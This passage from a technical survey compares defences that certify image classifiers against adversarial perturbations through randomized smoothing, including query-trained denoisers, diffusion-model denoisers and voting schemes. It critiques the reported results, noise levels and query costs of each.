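They argue that the skip connections overcome the autoencoder's loss of fine detail. This makes sense for ZO-RUDS, which has no autoencoder. In ZO-AE-RUDS, though, the skip connections are all inside the denoiser. The cleaned image must still pass through the short code, so any detail the code drops never reaches the closed model.

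### Three losses and the outputs they need

Verma and colleagues train the denoiser to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{CS}} + 4\,L_{\text{MMD}}.$$

None of the three terms compares pixels, as Zhang and colleagues' mean squared error did.

| Loss | What it compares | Available through queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $L_{\text{CE}}$ | Class probabilities on the clean and the denoised image | Yes, if the service returns scores |
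| Cosine similarity, $L_{\text{CS}}$ | Logits on the same two images | Not exactly, if the service returns only probabilities |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, $L_{\text{MMD}}$ | Features of a set of clean images and a set of denoised ones | Only if "features" means the model's outputs |

Logits are the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. The cosine loss measures whether the two lists of logits point in the same direction. Probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant, and that constant affects the cosine similarity. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (3, 1) give identical probabilities, but their cosine similarity is 0.95 instead of 1. A customer could get around this by taking logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their average, provided that the service does not round small probabilities to zero. The published formula adds the cosine similarity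 to a loss that training minimises, which would push the two outputs apart. This is presumably a slip, since the term reportedly helped slightly.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets. If a and a′ are the features of two clean images, b and b′ those of two denoised images, and k a function that scores how similar two feature lists are, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

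This loss is near zero when clean images resemble denoised images as much as images within each group resemble one another. The formula in the paper takes the features from f. "Features" usually means values in one of f's inner layers, which a closed model does not reveal. But according to the paper, training uses the model's predicted labels and probabilities, which would mean that the features are outputs or come from another, open network. If the features do come from an inner layer of f, the results with this loss are not query-only results.

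### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-110. All the figures, including those for earlier methods, come from Verma and colleagues' own runs, and every query-based method uses q = 192.

| Method | Gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS | RGE | 42.34 | 18.12 | 5.01 | 0.19 |
| ZO-RUDS | RGE | 77.89 | 58.92 | 38.31 | 21.93 |
| ZO-AE-DS | CGE | 70.90 | 53.45 | 33.21 | 12.45 |
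| ZO-AE-RUDS | RGE | 76.87 | 58.23 | 37.72 | 20.65 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | CGE | 79.87 | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |
| RDUNet | exact | 77.32 | 61.78 | 49.43 | 34.56 |
| RDUNet and autoencoder | exact | 79.95 | 63.24 | 49.21 | 35.82 |
| Original denoiser | exact, from a surrogate | 74.89 | 44.56 | 18.20 | 14.39 |
| Retrained classifier | exact | 76.22 | 61.20 | 43.23 | 25.67 |

The abstract reports gains of 35% and 9% on CIFAR-10. These are percentage points of accuracy before any attack, so they don't directly measure robustness. But the certified gains at radius 0.5 are similar, at 33 points without the autoencoder and 10 points with it.

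Verma and colleagues ran their own baselines, which slightly exaggerates their gain with the autoencoder. They measured 33.21% for ZO-AE-DS at radius 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues reported 35.50%. Against the published figure, the gain shrinks from 9.7 points to 7.4. The two groups' figures for ZO-DS at that radius are almost identical.

The claim that ZO-AE-RUDS outperforms a retrained classifier holds only at small radii. ZO-AE-RUDS matches the classifier at radius 0.5 and is two points behind at 0.75.

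The surrogate row provides a comparison that Zhang and colleagues left out. At radius 0.5, a denoiser trained on a surrogate certifies 18% of images, well below either U-Net method. But this row uses the old denoiser and the old losses. A customer with a surrogate could also train RDUNet on it, with exact gradients, full access to the surrogate's features and no queries. The table doesn't include this method, which would be the obvious one to compare with ZO-RUDS.

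### How much of the gain comes from the U-Net

Verma and colleagues repeated the training of ZO-AE-RUDS with fewer losses. Here their results stand next to those that Zhang and colleagues published for the original denoiser:

| Denoiser and losses | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN, squared error and cross-entropy | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| RDUNet, cross-entropy only | 54.90 | 36.01 | 17.03 |
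| RDUNet, all three losses | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |

With cross-entropy alone, the U-Net is less than one point better than DnCNN at every radius. Nearly all the improvement comes from the other two losses. Adding cosine similarity raised accuracy before any attack by about 1 point, and adding MMD raised it by another 6 or 7. MMD therefore matters most, but it may need access to the model's inner layers. The comparison is imperfect because DnCNN also had the squared-error loss and the two groups trained separately. Measured against Verma and colleagues' own ZO-AE-DS baseline, which is lower, the U-Net accounts for about 3 of the 10 points gained at radius 0.5.

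This breakdown covers only the version with an autoencoder. Without one, the gain over ZO-DS is far larger, and the U-Net may well account for a larger share of it. Training DnCNN with all three losses, and RDUNet with cross-entropy alone, would show how much the denoiser and the losses each contribute.

Verma and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance in the gradient estimates, which they measured at 0.0001 for RDUNet and 0.00032 for DnCNN. But when the estimates use random directions, their variance is proportional to the squared length of the true gradient. A network that already fits well has a shorter gradient, so its estimates vary less even if their directions are no more accurate. The denoiser's design could still help if it passed on less of the error than of the true gradient. Dividing the variance by the squared length of the gradient would test this.

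The results also fit the explanation badly. Adding the autoencoder while keeping random directions cuts the variance factor from 16 to 1 on CIFAR-10. This change greatly improves accuracy with the original denoiser but lowers it at every radius with RDUNet.

### Larger images

On STL-10, with 576 queries per estimate, Verma and colleagues report the following:

| Method | Gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
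|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS | RGE | 37.59 | 21.23 | 8.67 | 2.56 |
| ZO-AE-DS | CGE | 44.78 | 33.41 | 26.10 | 16.43 |
| ZO-RUDS | RGE | 58.20 | 47.83 | 40.32 | 29.89 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | RGE | 52.47 | 42.14 | 35.81 | 24.17 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | CGE | 68.29 | 57.93 | 47.31 | 33.22 |

If these figures hold up, they remove much of the objection that the earlier method has low accuracy on unaltered STL-10 images. ZO-AE-RUDS classifies 68% of these images correctly, not far below the 76.6% of Zhang and colleagues' undefended classifier.

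For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the paper reports gains before any attack of 24.81 points for ZO-RUDS and 25.84 for ZO-AE-RUDS. It gives the image size as 299 by 299 pixels, but the dataset's pictures are 64 by 64, so they were presumably enlarged. Enlarging a picture adds values to estimate but no real detail, so enlarged pictures are a weak test of whether a denoiser preserves detail.

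They also repeated the defence on CIFAR-10 with two other classifiers, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The results were within about one point of those for ResNet-110, so the method does not seem to depend on the closed model's architecture.

### Better certificates from fewer queries

More queries give a better gradient estimate, so they should give a better denoiser. On CIFAR-10 this is true before an attack, but at larger radii the order reverses:

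| Method | Queries per estimate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-RUDS | 20 | 62.10 | 42.43 | 36.23 | 24.56 |
| ZO-RUDS | 100 | 74.60 | 58.71 | 39.56 | 27.82 |
| ZO-RUDS | 192 | 77.89 | 58.92 | 38.31 | 21.93 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | 20 | 63.59 | 51.34 | 39.01 | 30.23 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | 100 | 76.34 | 62.46 | 44.29 | 30.22 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | 192 | 79.87 | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |

At radius 0.75, ZO-AE-RUDS certifies 7 points more with 20 queries than with 192. The paper labels all the ZO-AE-RUDS rows CGE, but CGE cannot run on 20 queries when the code has 192 numbers. The 20-query and 100-query runs probably used random directions, because the ZO-AE-DS baselines beside them nearly match the figures that Zhang and colleagues obtained with random directions. If so, the drop with more queries is even stranger, because ZO-AE-RUDS with 192 random directions certifies 20.65% at radius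 0.75, almost 10 points less than with 100.

More smoothing noise would normally produce this pattern of lower accuracy before an attack and higher accuracy at large radii, but Verma and colleagues' own results with more noise are worse at every radius. Perhaps the runs differed in some other setting, or results vary this much from one run to the next. If they do vary this much, the 7 points that the extra losses add at radius 0.5 could be partly due to chance. The 33-point gain over ZO-DS is too large to explain this way.

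The 20-query result matters especially to a paying customer, because training would take about a tenth as many queries and the denoiser would still certify more images at radius 0.5 than ZO-AE-DS does with 192. Somebody should repeat that run before anyone relies on it.

### What exactly gets perturbed

The paper describes the gradient estimate in two incompatible ways. One equation adds the random direction to the denoiser's parameters, while the pseudocode for ZO-RUDS adds it to the denoised image. With 192 directions, the variance factor is 16 for a CIFAR-10 image but about 52,000 for ten million parameters, and a U-Net of this depth usually has millions. Training could hardly have worked with estimates that noisy, so the pseudocode is probably right.

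The number of queries is similarly uncertain. For ZO-AE-RUDS, the equation compares the loss one step above and below each coordinate. This cancels part of the error from curvature, but it would take 384 queries per image, or 11.5 billion over 600 passes. The reported training time is 33 minutes per pass for ZO-AE-RUDS and 30 for ZO-RUDS, which does not suggest that the number of queries doubled.

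The noise level is unclear in the same way as in Zhang and colleagues' paper. The text gives a variance of 0.25, which would mean σ = 0.5. But the main results almost certainly use σ = 0.25, because a separate table for σ = 0.5 has lower figures and the table for the other classifiers states σ = 0.25.

The results for σ = 1.0 are harder to explain. ZO-RUDS classifies 55% of images correctly before an attack but certifies only 4% at radius 0.75, although that radius requires only 77% of the votes at this noise level. Cohen and colleagues' retrained classifier was less accurate at the same noise level but certified 22% at radius 1.0. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which σ was used in the radius formula.

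Mistakes in the description of training make the method harder to reproduce, but they can't invalidate a certificate computed with the correct σ. The dblp bibliography lists Verma and colleagues' paper only as a preprint, so peer reviewers may never have raised these questions.

### Estimating a few weights instead of every pixel

DeepZero, the method of Chen and colleagues, lowers the number of slopes to estimate without compressing the image. It applies CGE to a small set of the denoiser's own weights. To choose the set, it estimates how much removing each weight would disturb training, again using only loss values. In a denoiser already trained on mean squared error, almost all the weights worth keeping were in the first and last layers, so Chen and colleagues tuned only the last layer. In a standard DnCNN for colour images, that layer has 1,728 weights regardless of image size, while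 a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 values.

On the ten-class ImageNet subset, with 1,152 queries per estimate, they report:

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, exact gradients | 89.33 | 81.67 | 68.87 | 49.80 |
| ZO-AE-DS | 63.60 | 52.80 | 43.13 | 32.73 |
| DeepZero | 86.02 | 76.61 | 61.80 | 43.05 |

DeepZero recovers most of what the autoencoder lost. It also needs far fewer queries, because fine-tuning took only 20 passes through the data. That is about 0.9 billion queries, compared with 27 billion for 600 passes at the same rate.

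It is unclear how much those queries contributed. The denoiser had already trained for 90 passes on mean squared error, which requires no queries. The learning rate for fine-tuning started at 10⁻⁵ and fell tenfold every four passes, so the last layer may have changed very little. The table doesn't include a result for the denoiser before fine-tuning. If that result were close to 61.80%, a customer could skip the queries and keep nearly all the benefit.

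Verma and colleagues found that pre-training harmed RDUNet, as Zhang and colleagues had found for DnCNN. The pre-trained version did very well at first but then stopped improving, ending at 29.56% at radius 0.5, compared with 42.90% for the version trained from scratch. A short fine-tuning run may use queries better than a long one. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues compare their method with the other's.

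### Later work

Defences trained from queries alone appear to be rare after 2023. Several newer papers instead propose defences against attackers who can only query the model. *PuriDefense* (2024) places several purifying networks in front of the model and picks one at random for each query. An attacker who compares two answers may then be comparing two different systems, which slows the estimation of gradients. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* shapes the gradients that an attacker can infer from the scores. This method needs the model's derivatives and adds about 15% to the time per answer, so it is useful to a provider but not to a customer.

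Better gradient estimates have come from research on privacy. Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, train models on sensitive data using only loss values, to which they add noise. To guide the search, they compute exact gradients on similar public data. One of their methods puts k public gradients into the columns of a matrix G and tries only directions that combine them:

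$$\hat\nabla \ell(w) = \frac{\ell(w + \lambda G u) - \ell(w - \lambda G u)}{2\lambda}\, G u.$$

Here w holds the model's parameters, λ is a small step and u is a random list of k numbers, so the search has k dimensions instead of one per parameter. Gong and Li's experiments are about private training, not black-box defence, and a closed model would not supply the public gradients.

A defender could instead use five open classifiers as surrogates, computing the gradient at the cleaned image through each and using a few queries to find the combination that most lowers the closed model's loss. On CIFAR-10, an estimate from 192 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the true gradient, so a surrogate's gradient would not have to be very accurate to do better. The drawback is that a surrogate that doesn't use a feature the closed model relies on will miss that feature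 at every training step, whereas random errors tend to cancel over many steps.

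## A pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser

A customer can skip training if someone has already published a good denoiser for similar images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a public diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to denoise inputs to an unchanged classifier. This defence reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 31% for Salman and colleagues' surrogate-trained denoiser. It uses no training queries, and the classifier only has to return labels.

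### Matching the noise levels

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. In training, a clean image x is mixed with Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen level t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The constant $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1, where the image is almost clean, to near 0, where it is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and t and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

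Randomized smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its noisy copies have the form x + δ, where δ has standard deviation σ. Multiplying a copy by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ gives $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x$ plus noise of variance $\alpha\sigma^2$. The diffusion model expects variance 1 − α, so the two match when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

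The certificates use pixel values from 0 to 1, but these diffusion models use −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. Noise of σ = 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5, and α = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894 and runs the network at the level t whose α is closest to 0.8. The matching α is 0.5 for σ = 0.5 and 0.2 for σ = 1.0.

Forgetting to double σ when choosing t would only make the denoiser work badly, but forgetting to convert the radius back to the 0-to-1 scale would make the stated radius twice what the proof supports.

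Removing the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ and undoing the scaling gives the cleaned image in a single step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta - \sigma\hat\epsilon.$$

Both x and σ are on the −1 to 1 scale here. Microsoft's published code clips pixel values before denoising. A customer who uses a diffusion model should not do this, because clipped noise is no longer Gaussian and the model has not learned to remove it.

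### One step or many

Image generators repeat the denoising hundreds of times. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler blends that estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues used only the first estimate, which takes far less computation, and found that classifiers recognised the resulting images better than those from repeated denoising.

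They reason that the noisy image contains all the available information about the original, and each addition of fresh noise destroys some of it. Denoising in a single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while denoising in many steps gives a sharp image with some invented details, which may belong to a different class.

However, a sampler that takes many steps without adding fresh noise did better than a single step. The table gives the percentage of noisy CIFAR-10 images that each classifier labelled correctly after denoising, which is not certified accuracy.

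| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | 18 steps, no fresh noise | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | One step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer | 18 steps, no fresh noise | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

Blur probably also contributes to this result, since a single step, like any denoiser trained on squared error, returns roughly an average of the possible originals. The Wide-ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, gained much more from the sharper images than the transformer, which was first trained on a larger collection. Loss of information cannot explain the result, because extra steps without fresh noise add no information about the original. The 18 steps take 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 3.5 million runs.

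### Why it beats an ordinary denoiser

Used for one step, a diffusion model does the same job as the denoisers that Salman and colleagues trained. To find out why it does the job better, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They then measured how often the vision transformer recognised the denoised images:

| Noise in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
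|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| The three levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full range, as usual for diffusion models | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A model trained on several noise levels removes each of them better than a model trained on that level alone. At σ = 0.5, training on the full range adds 12 points. Any defender who trains a denoiser on squared error can benefit, because varying the noise during training requires nothing extra. The defender can also change σ later without retraining. A model trained on a single level performs poorly after such a change, and the one trained only at σ = 0.25 scored 16.2% at σ = 0.5.

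### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. They ran certification on 1,000 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last row of the table gives the best result at each radius from several models trained for smoothing.

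| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Trained for smoothing | – | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

In the paper's own comparison, its method has the best ImageNet results only at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although the paper claims the best results up to radius 2. Models trained for smoothing are slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model generates content that was not in the image when the noise is very strong. The number of noisy copies may also matter at radius 3.0. With σ = 1.0 and α = 0.001, certifying that radius requires at least 9,997 matching votes from 10,000 copies, and Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 copies.

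No single system achieves all the headline figures, because the defender must choose σ in advance. A defender who wants the 13.1% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 has to accept 60.0% accuracy on unattacked inputs, instead of 82.8%.

On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and the vision transformer reached a certified accuracy of 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The best model trained for smoothing scored about the same at 0.5 (63.4%) and about seven points higher at 0.75 and 1.0.

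The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics processor, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes

$$100{,}000 / 825 \approx 121 \text{ seconds},$$

or about two minutes. Certifying the whole test set of 10,000 images at one noise level takes two weeks. A prediction from 100 copies takes an eighth of a second. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured a similar speed on a consumer graphics card, at 14 seconds for 10,000 copies.

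The ImageNet time is less clear. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Read literally, that means more than four hours for 10,000 copies, but it would be about eight minutes if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch. A customer of a remote service would run only the diffusion model locally.

### Voting over several denoised images

Random denoising steps can help if the defender runs them several times and compares the results. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times with different random numbers, using 10 steps each time. The classifier labels all 40 images, and the most common label becomes that copy's vote.

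Their theory explains why this should work. Given a noisy image $x_a$, an ideal many-step process returns a clean image z with probability density proportional to

$$p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|z - x_a\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where p(z) measures how common such an image is in the training data. The process therefore favours pictures that are both realistic and close to the noisy one. Suppose 60% of the plausible originals are frogs and 40% are toads. Averaging them in one step may produce a blur that the classifier takes for a leaf, and a single random run gives a toad 40% of the time. A vote over 40 runs usually gives "frog". With a perfect diffusion model, a perfect classifier and unlimited runs, no other method could label noisy images more accurately.

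Xiao and colleagues also prove which inputs would receive the right label if the process always returned the densest point of this distribution. When two clean images are equally common, the boundary between them lies halfway, and when one is more common, the boundary lies farther from it. The region of inputs that receive a given label can combine the areas around many images of that class, so it may be much larger than the area around any one of them. The working system samples images instead of finding the densest point, so its certificates still come from counting votes under noise.

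The 40 labels must count as one vote in that calculation because they all come from the same noisy copy, and the confidence bound assumes independent votes.

| Dataset and method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one step, original results | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet, one step, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
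| ImageNet, DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one step, original results | 63.0 | 32.1 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, one step, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 56.2 | 31.0 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 64.6 | 37.4 | – | – | – |

On ImageNet, DensePure clearly outperforms both the original and rerun results of the one-step method. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it leads the rerun by 8.4 points but the original result by only 1.6.

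Their other tests help settle whether to use one step or many. Using more random steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote, as Carlini and colleagues' explanation predicts, but raised it with the vote. The gain was again larger for a weaker classifier. At radius 0.75 on ImageNet, DensePure raised a Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy from 48% to 61%.

This will be expensive for a customer who pays per query, because each noisy copy now takes 40 queries and 400 runs of the diffusion model. At a tenth of a cent per query, a prediction from 100 copies costs $4 instead of $0.10, and a certificate from 10,000 copies costs $400 instead of $10. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and report that 10 runs of two steps each still give useful certificates, which would cut the number of queries to a quarter.

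In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify a many-step process that starts from pure noise. A noisy measurement of the input guides each step. They use tools from differential privacy, which limits how much an output can reveal about its input, to bound the combined influence of all the steps. They report better accuracy on ImageNet with and without certification.

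### Defending without any images

A diffusion model trained on ImageNet suits ImageNet-like images. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has no images and knows only the names of the classes. They used DeepFloyd-IF, a public model that generates images from text.

Many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, are unsuitable because they denoise a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. DeepFloyd-IF works on pixels. It generates a small image and then enlarges it with a second diffusion model, which receives both a noisy large image and the small image stretched to the same size. Choi and colleagues use only this second model because it has learned to preserve content instead of inventing it. They supply the noisy input as both images and leave the text prompt empty.

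The enlarging model is designed for a second input that is blurrier than a full-size photograph. Choi and colleagues compensate by giving it a noise level t 1.8 times the correct value for that input. With σ = 0.5, this raised ImageNet accuracy before any attack from 28.8% to 42.0%. They chose 1.8 using a small set of ImageNet pictures, so the method is not entirely data-free.

An optional second stage fine-tunes the denoiser and then the classifier on images generated by the text-to-image model, one for each class name. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for CLIP, which matches images to text labels, and for a ResNet-50.

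| Defence | CLIP, 0.5 | CLIP, 1.0 | ResNet-50, 0.5 | ResNet-50, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image denoiser | 29.6 | 17.6 | 47.0 | 27.4 |
| The same, with adaptation | 34.2 | 20.6 | 50.4 | 34.0 |
| ImageNet diffusion model | 30.2 | 19.8 | 49.2 | 33.2 |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | – | – | 48.6 | 37.0 |

Without adaptation, the general-purpose denoiser is within about two points of the ImageNet model at radius 0.5. This is the version a query-only customer can use, because adapting the classifier requires its parameters and adapting the denoiser uses the classifier's gradients.

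Choi and colleagues suggest using zeroth-order optimisation to adapt the denoiser for commercial services. With 192 random directions, and so 193 queries per image, their schedule of 500 steps with 24 images each would take only about 2.3 million queries, far below the billions needed to train a denoiser from scratch. But the variance factor for a 224 by 224 pixel image would be 784, so the estimates would be almost pure noise unless the defender searched fewer dimensions.

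### A fairer comparison with query-trained denoisers

At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the diffusion denoiser reaches 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 35.5% for ZO-AE-DS, Zhang and colleagues' query-trained defence. Much of this gap is unrelated to how the denoisers were trained. The diffusion denoiser was paired with an 87-million-parameter vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of other images, while Zhang and colleagues defended a ResNet-110. The diffusion denoiser also has 50 million parameters, compared with roughly half a million for theirs.

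Other experiments put the same diffusion model in front of weaker classifiers, so the classifier's contribution can be measured separately. Carlini and colleagues tested a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* includes a run with a ResNet-110.

| Denoiser | Classifier | Queries for training | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
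| Diffusion model | Vision transformer, extra data | none | 76.7 | 63.0 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet | none | 70.6 | 55.7 |
| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | none | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| ZO-AE-DS | ResNet-110 | 5.8 billion | 54.9 | 35.5 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | ResNet-110 | at least 5.8 billion | 61.3 | 42.9 |

With the same type of classifier, the diffusion model's lead over ZO-AE-DS at radius 0.5 shrinks from 27 points to 10. Its lead over ZO-AE-RUDS, Verma and colleagues' U-Net version, is only two points, which could easily be chance because the ResNet-110 run certified 500 images. Training through queries can apparently make a much smaller denoiser about as effective as a diffusion model, if Verma and colleagues' results hold up and their losses can be computed from the classifier's outputs alone. But the diffusion model requires no training queries.

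On ImageNet, the denoiser similarly seems to account for part of the gain. Salman and colleagues' 31% at radius 0.5 came from a ResNet-50. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model raised this type of classifier to 49.2%, about the same as retraining it on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1%, and the additional 22 points seem to come from their stronger classifier, which a customer with a closed model cannot choose.

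### When training through queries is still worthwhile

The clearest case for training through queries is a type of image that no public generative model covers. Choi and colleagues tested satellite photographs, skin lesions and diseased crops, using CLIP and their adapted denoiser:

| Images | CLIP alone, no attack | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Share remaining at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
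| ImageNet | 58.2 | 53.4 | 34.2 | 64% |
| Satellite | 42.6 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 28% |
| Skin lesions | 27.3 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 17% |
| Crop diseases | 20.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 26% |

CLIP is a poor classifier for these specialised images, but that does not fully explain the results, because most of the predictions that were correct at radius 0 had too few agreeing votes to be certified at a radius of 0.5. The hospital with a sealed diagnostic network should expect similar trouble from a general-purpose denoiser.

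Even then, the hospital can first use its archive of scans to train its own diffusion model, or a smaller denoiser that handles many noise levels. Fine-tuning through queries is worthwhile only if that denoiser still removes details that the diagnostic network depends on. None of the studies compares a denoiser trained on many noise levels with the same denoiser after fine-tuning through queries, so the benefit of fine-tuning is unknown.

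Speed is another possible reason. A diffusion model with 552 million parameters has to run on every noisy copy of every input. A customer who screens millions of pictures a day might prefer to train a small denoiser once and run that instead. But the customer could train the small network to imitate the diffusion model's outputs, which would again require no queries.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

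Much of the recent progress depends on changing the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images and reports 74% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. These figures come from 100 test images, so each could be off by eight or nine points. DensePure reached 77.8%, 67.0% and 25.8% at the same radii in 2022 with an unchanged classifier. Among the methods described here, DensePure still has the highest ImageNet figures for a defender who can only query the model.

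In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to classify noisy images directly. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, with about 1/85 of the computation. Because the network replaces the classifier, it cannot defend a closed model.

Sun and colleagues prove that σ need not be fixed in advance and can depend on the input, provided that it stays constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image and to certify a radius within which that choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total failure probability is the sum of the two failure probabilities.

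The labels for training this second classifier come from certifying training images at each noise level, which requires only the closed model's labels. With 100 copies at each of three levels, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 15 million queries. Without fine-tuning the main classifier, the results do not justify that many queries. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 54.6% and 40.4% for the adaptive version. The adaptive version did better only at radius 2.0, which a σ of 0.5 cannot certify with 10,000 copies.

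*LipNeXt* (2026) rejects smoothing and instead uses networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change, which gives certificates with no failure probability. It argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the chance takes far more noisy copies. The second point is overstated, since a much lower failure probability reduces the radius only slightly. Smoothing still has the disadvantage of needing thousands of runs per image, but a customer cannot redesign a closed model to avoid them.

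## Denoising errors and attempts to correct them

Carlini and colleagues' classifier correctly classified 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs, but only 60.0% after noise of σ = 1.0 and diffusion denoising. Some of the added errors come from hallucination, in which the cleaned image shows an object of the wrong class. Others come from covariate shift, in which the cleaned image shows the right object but differs systematically from the photographs the classifier was trained on. The largest gains since 2024 have come from fine-tuning the classifier, which a customer who can only query the model cannot do. That customer can still change the denoising or the noise, but these changes have produced smaller gains.

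### How each error costs votes

Suppose a customer adds noise with σ = 0.5 to 100 copies of an elephant photograph and denoises them. In 10 of the results, the elephant has become a rhinoceros, and the classifier labels them "rhinoceros". Another 6 still show an elephant, but its skin is unnaturally smooth, and the classifier labels them "statue". The other 84 get the label "elephant". If these shares are exact, the radius formula gives:

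| Copies labelled "elephant" | $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 84, with both errors | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 90, if the classifier recognised smooth-skinned elephants | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 94, if the denoiser produced no rhinoceroses | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Hallucination can also lead to a certificate for the wrong class. If 80 of the copies became rhinoceroses, the customer would certify "rhinoceros" within a radius of 0.42. Jeong and Shin (2023) observed in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that smoothed classifiers often make such confident mistakes.

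Both errors start with a wrong estimate of the noise. If ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the denoiser's estimate, the image after one-step denoising is

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

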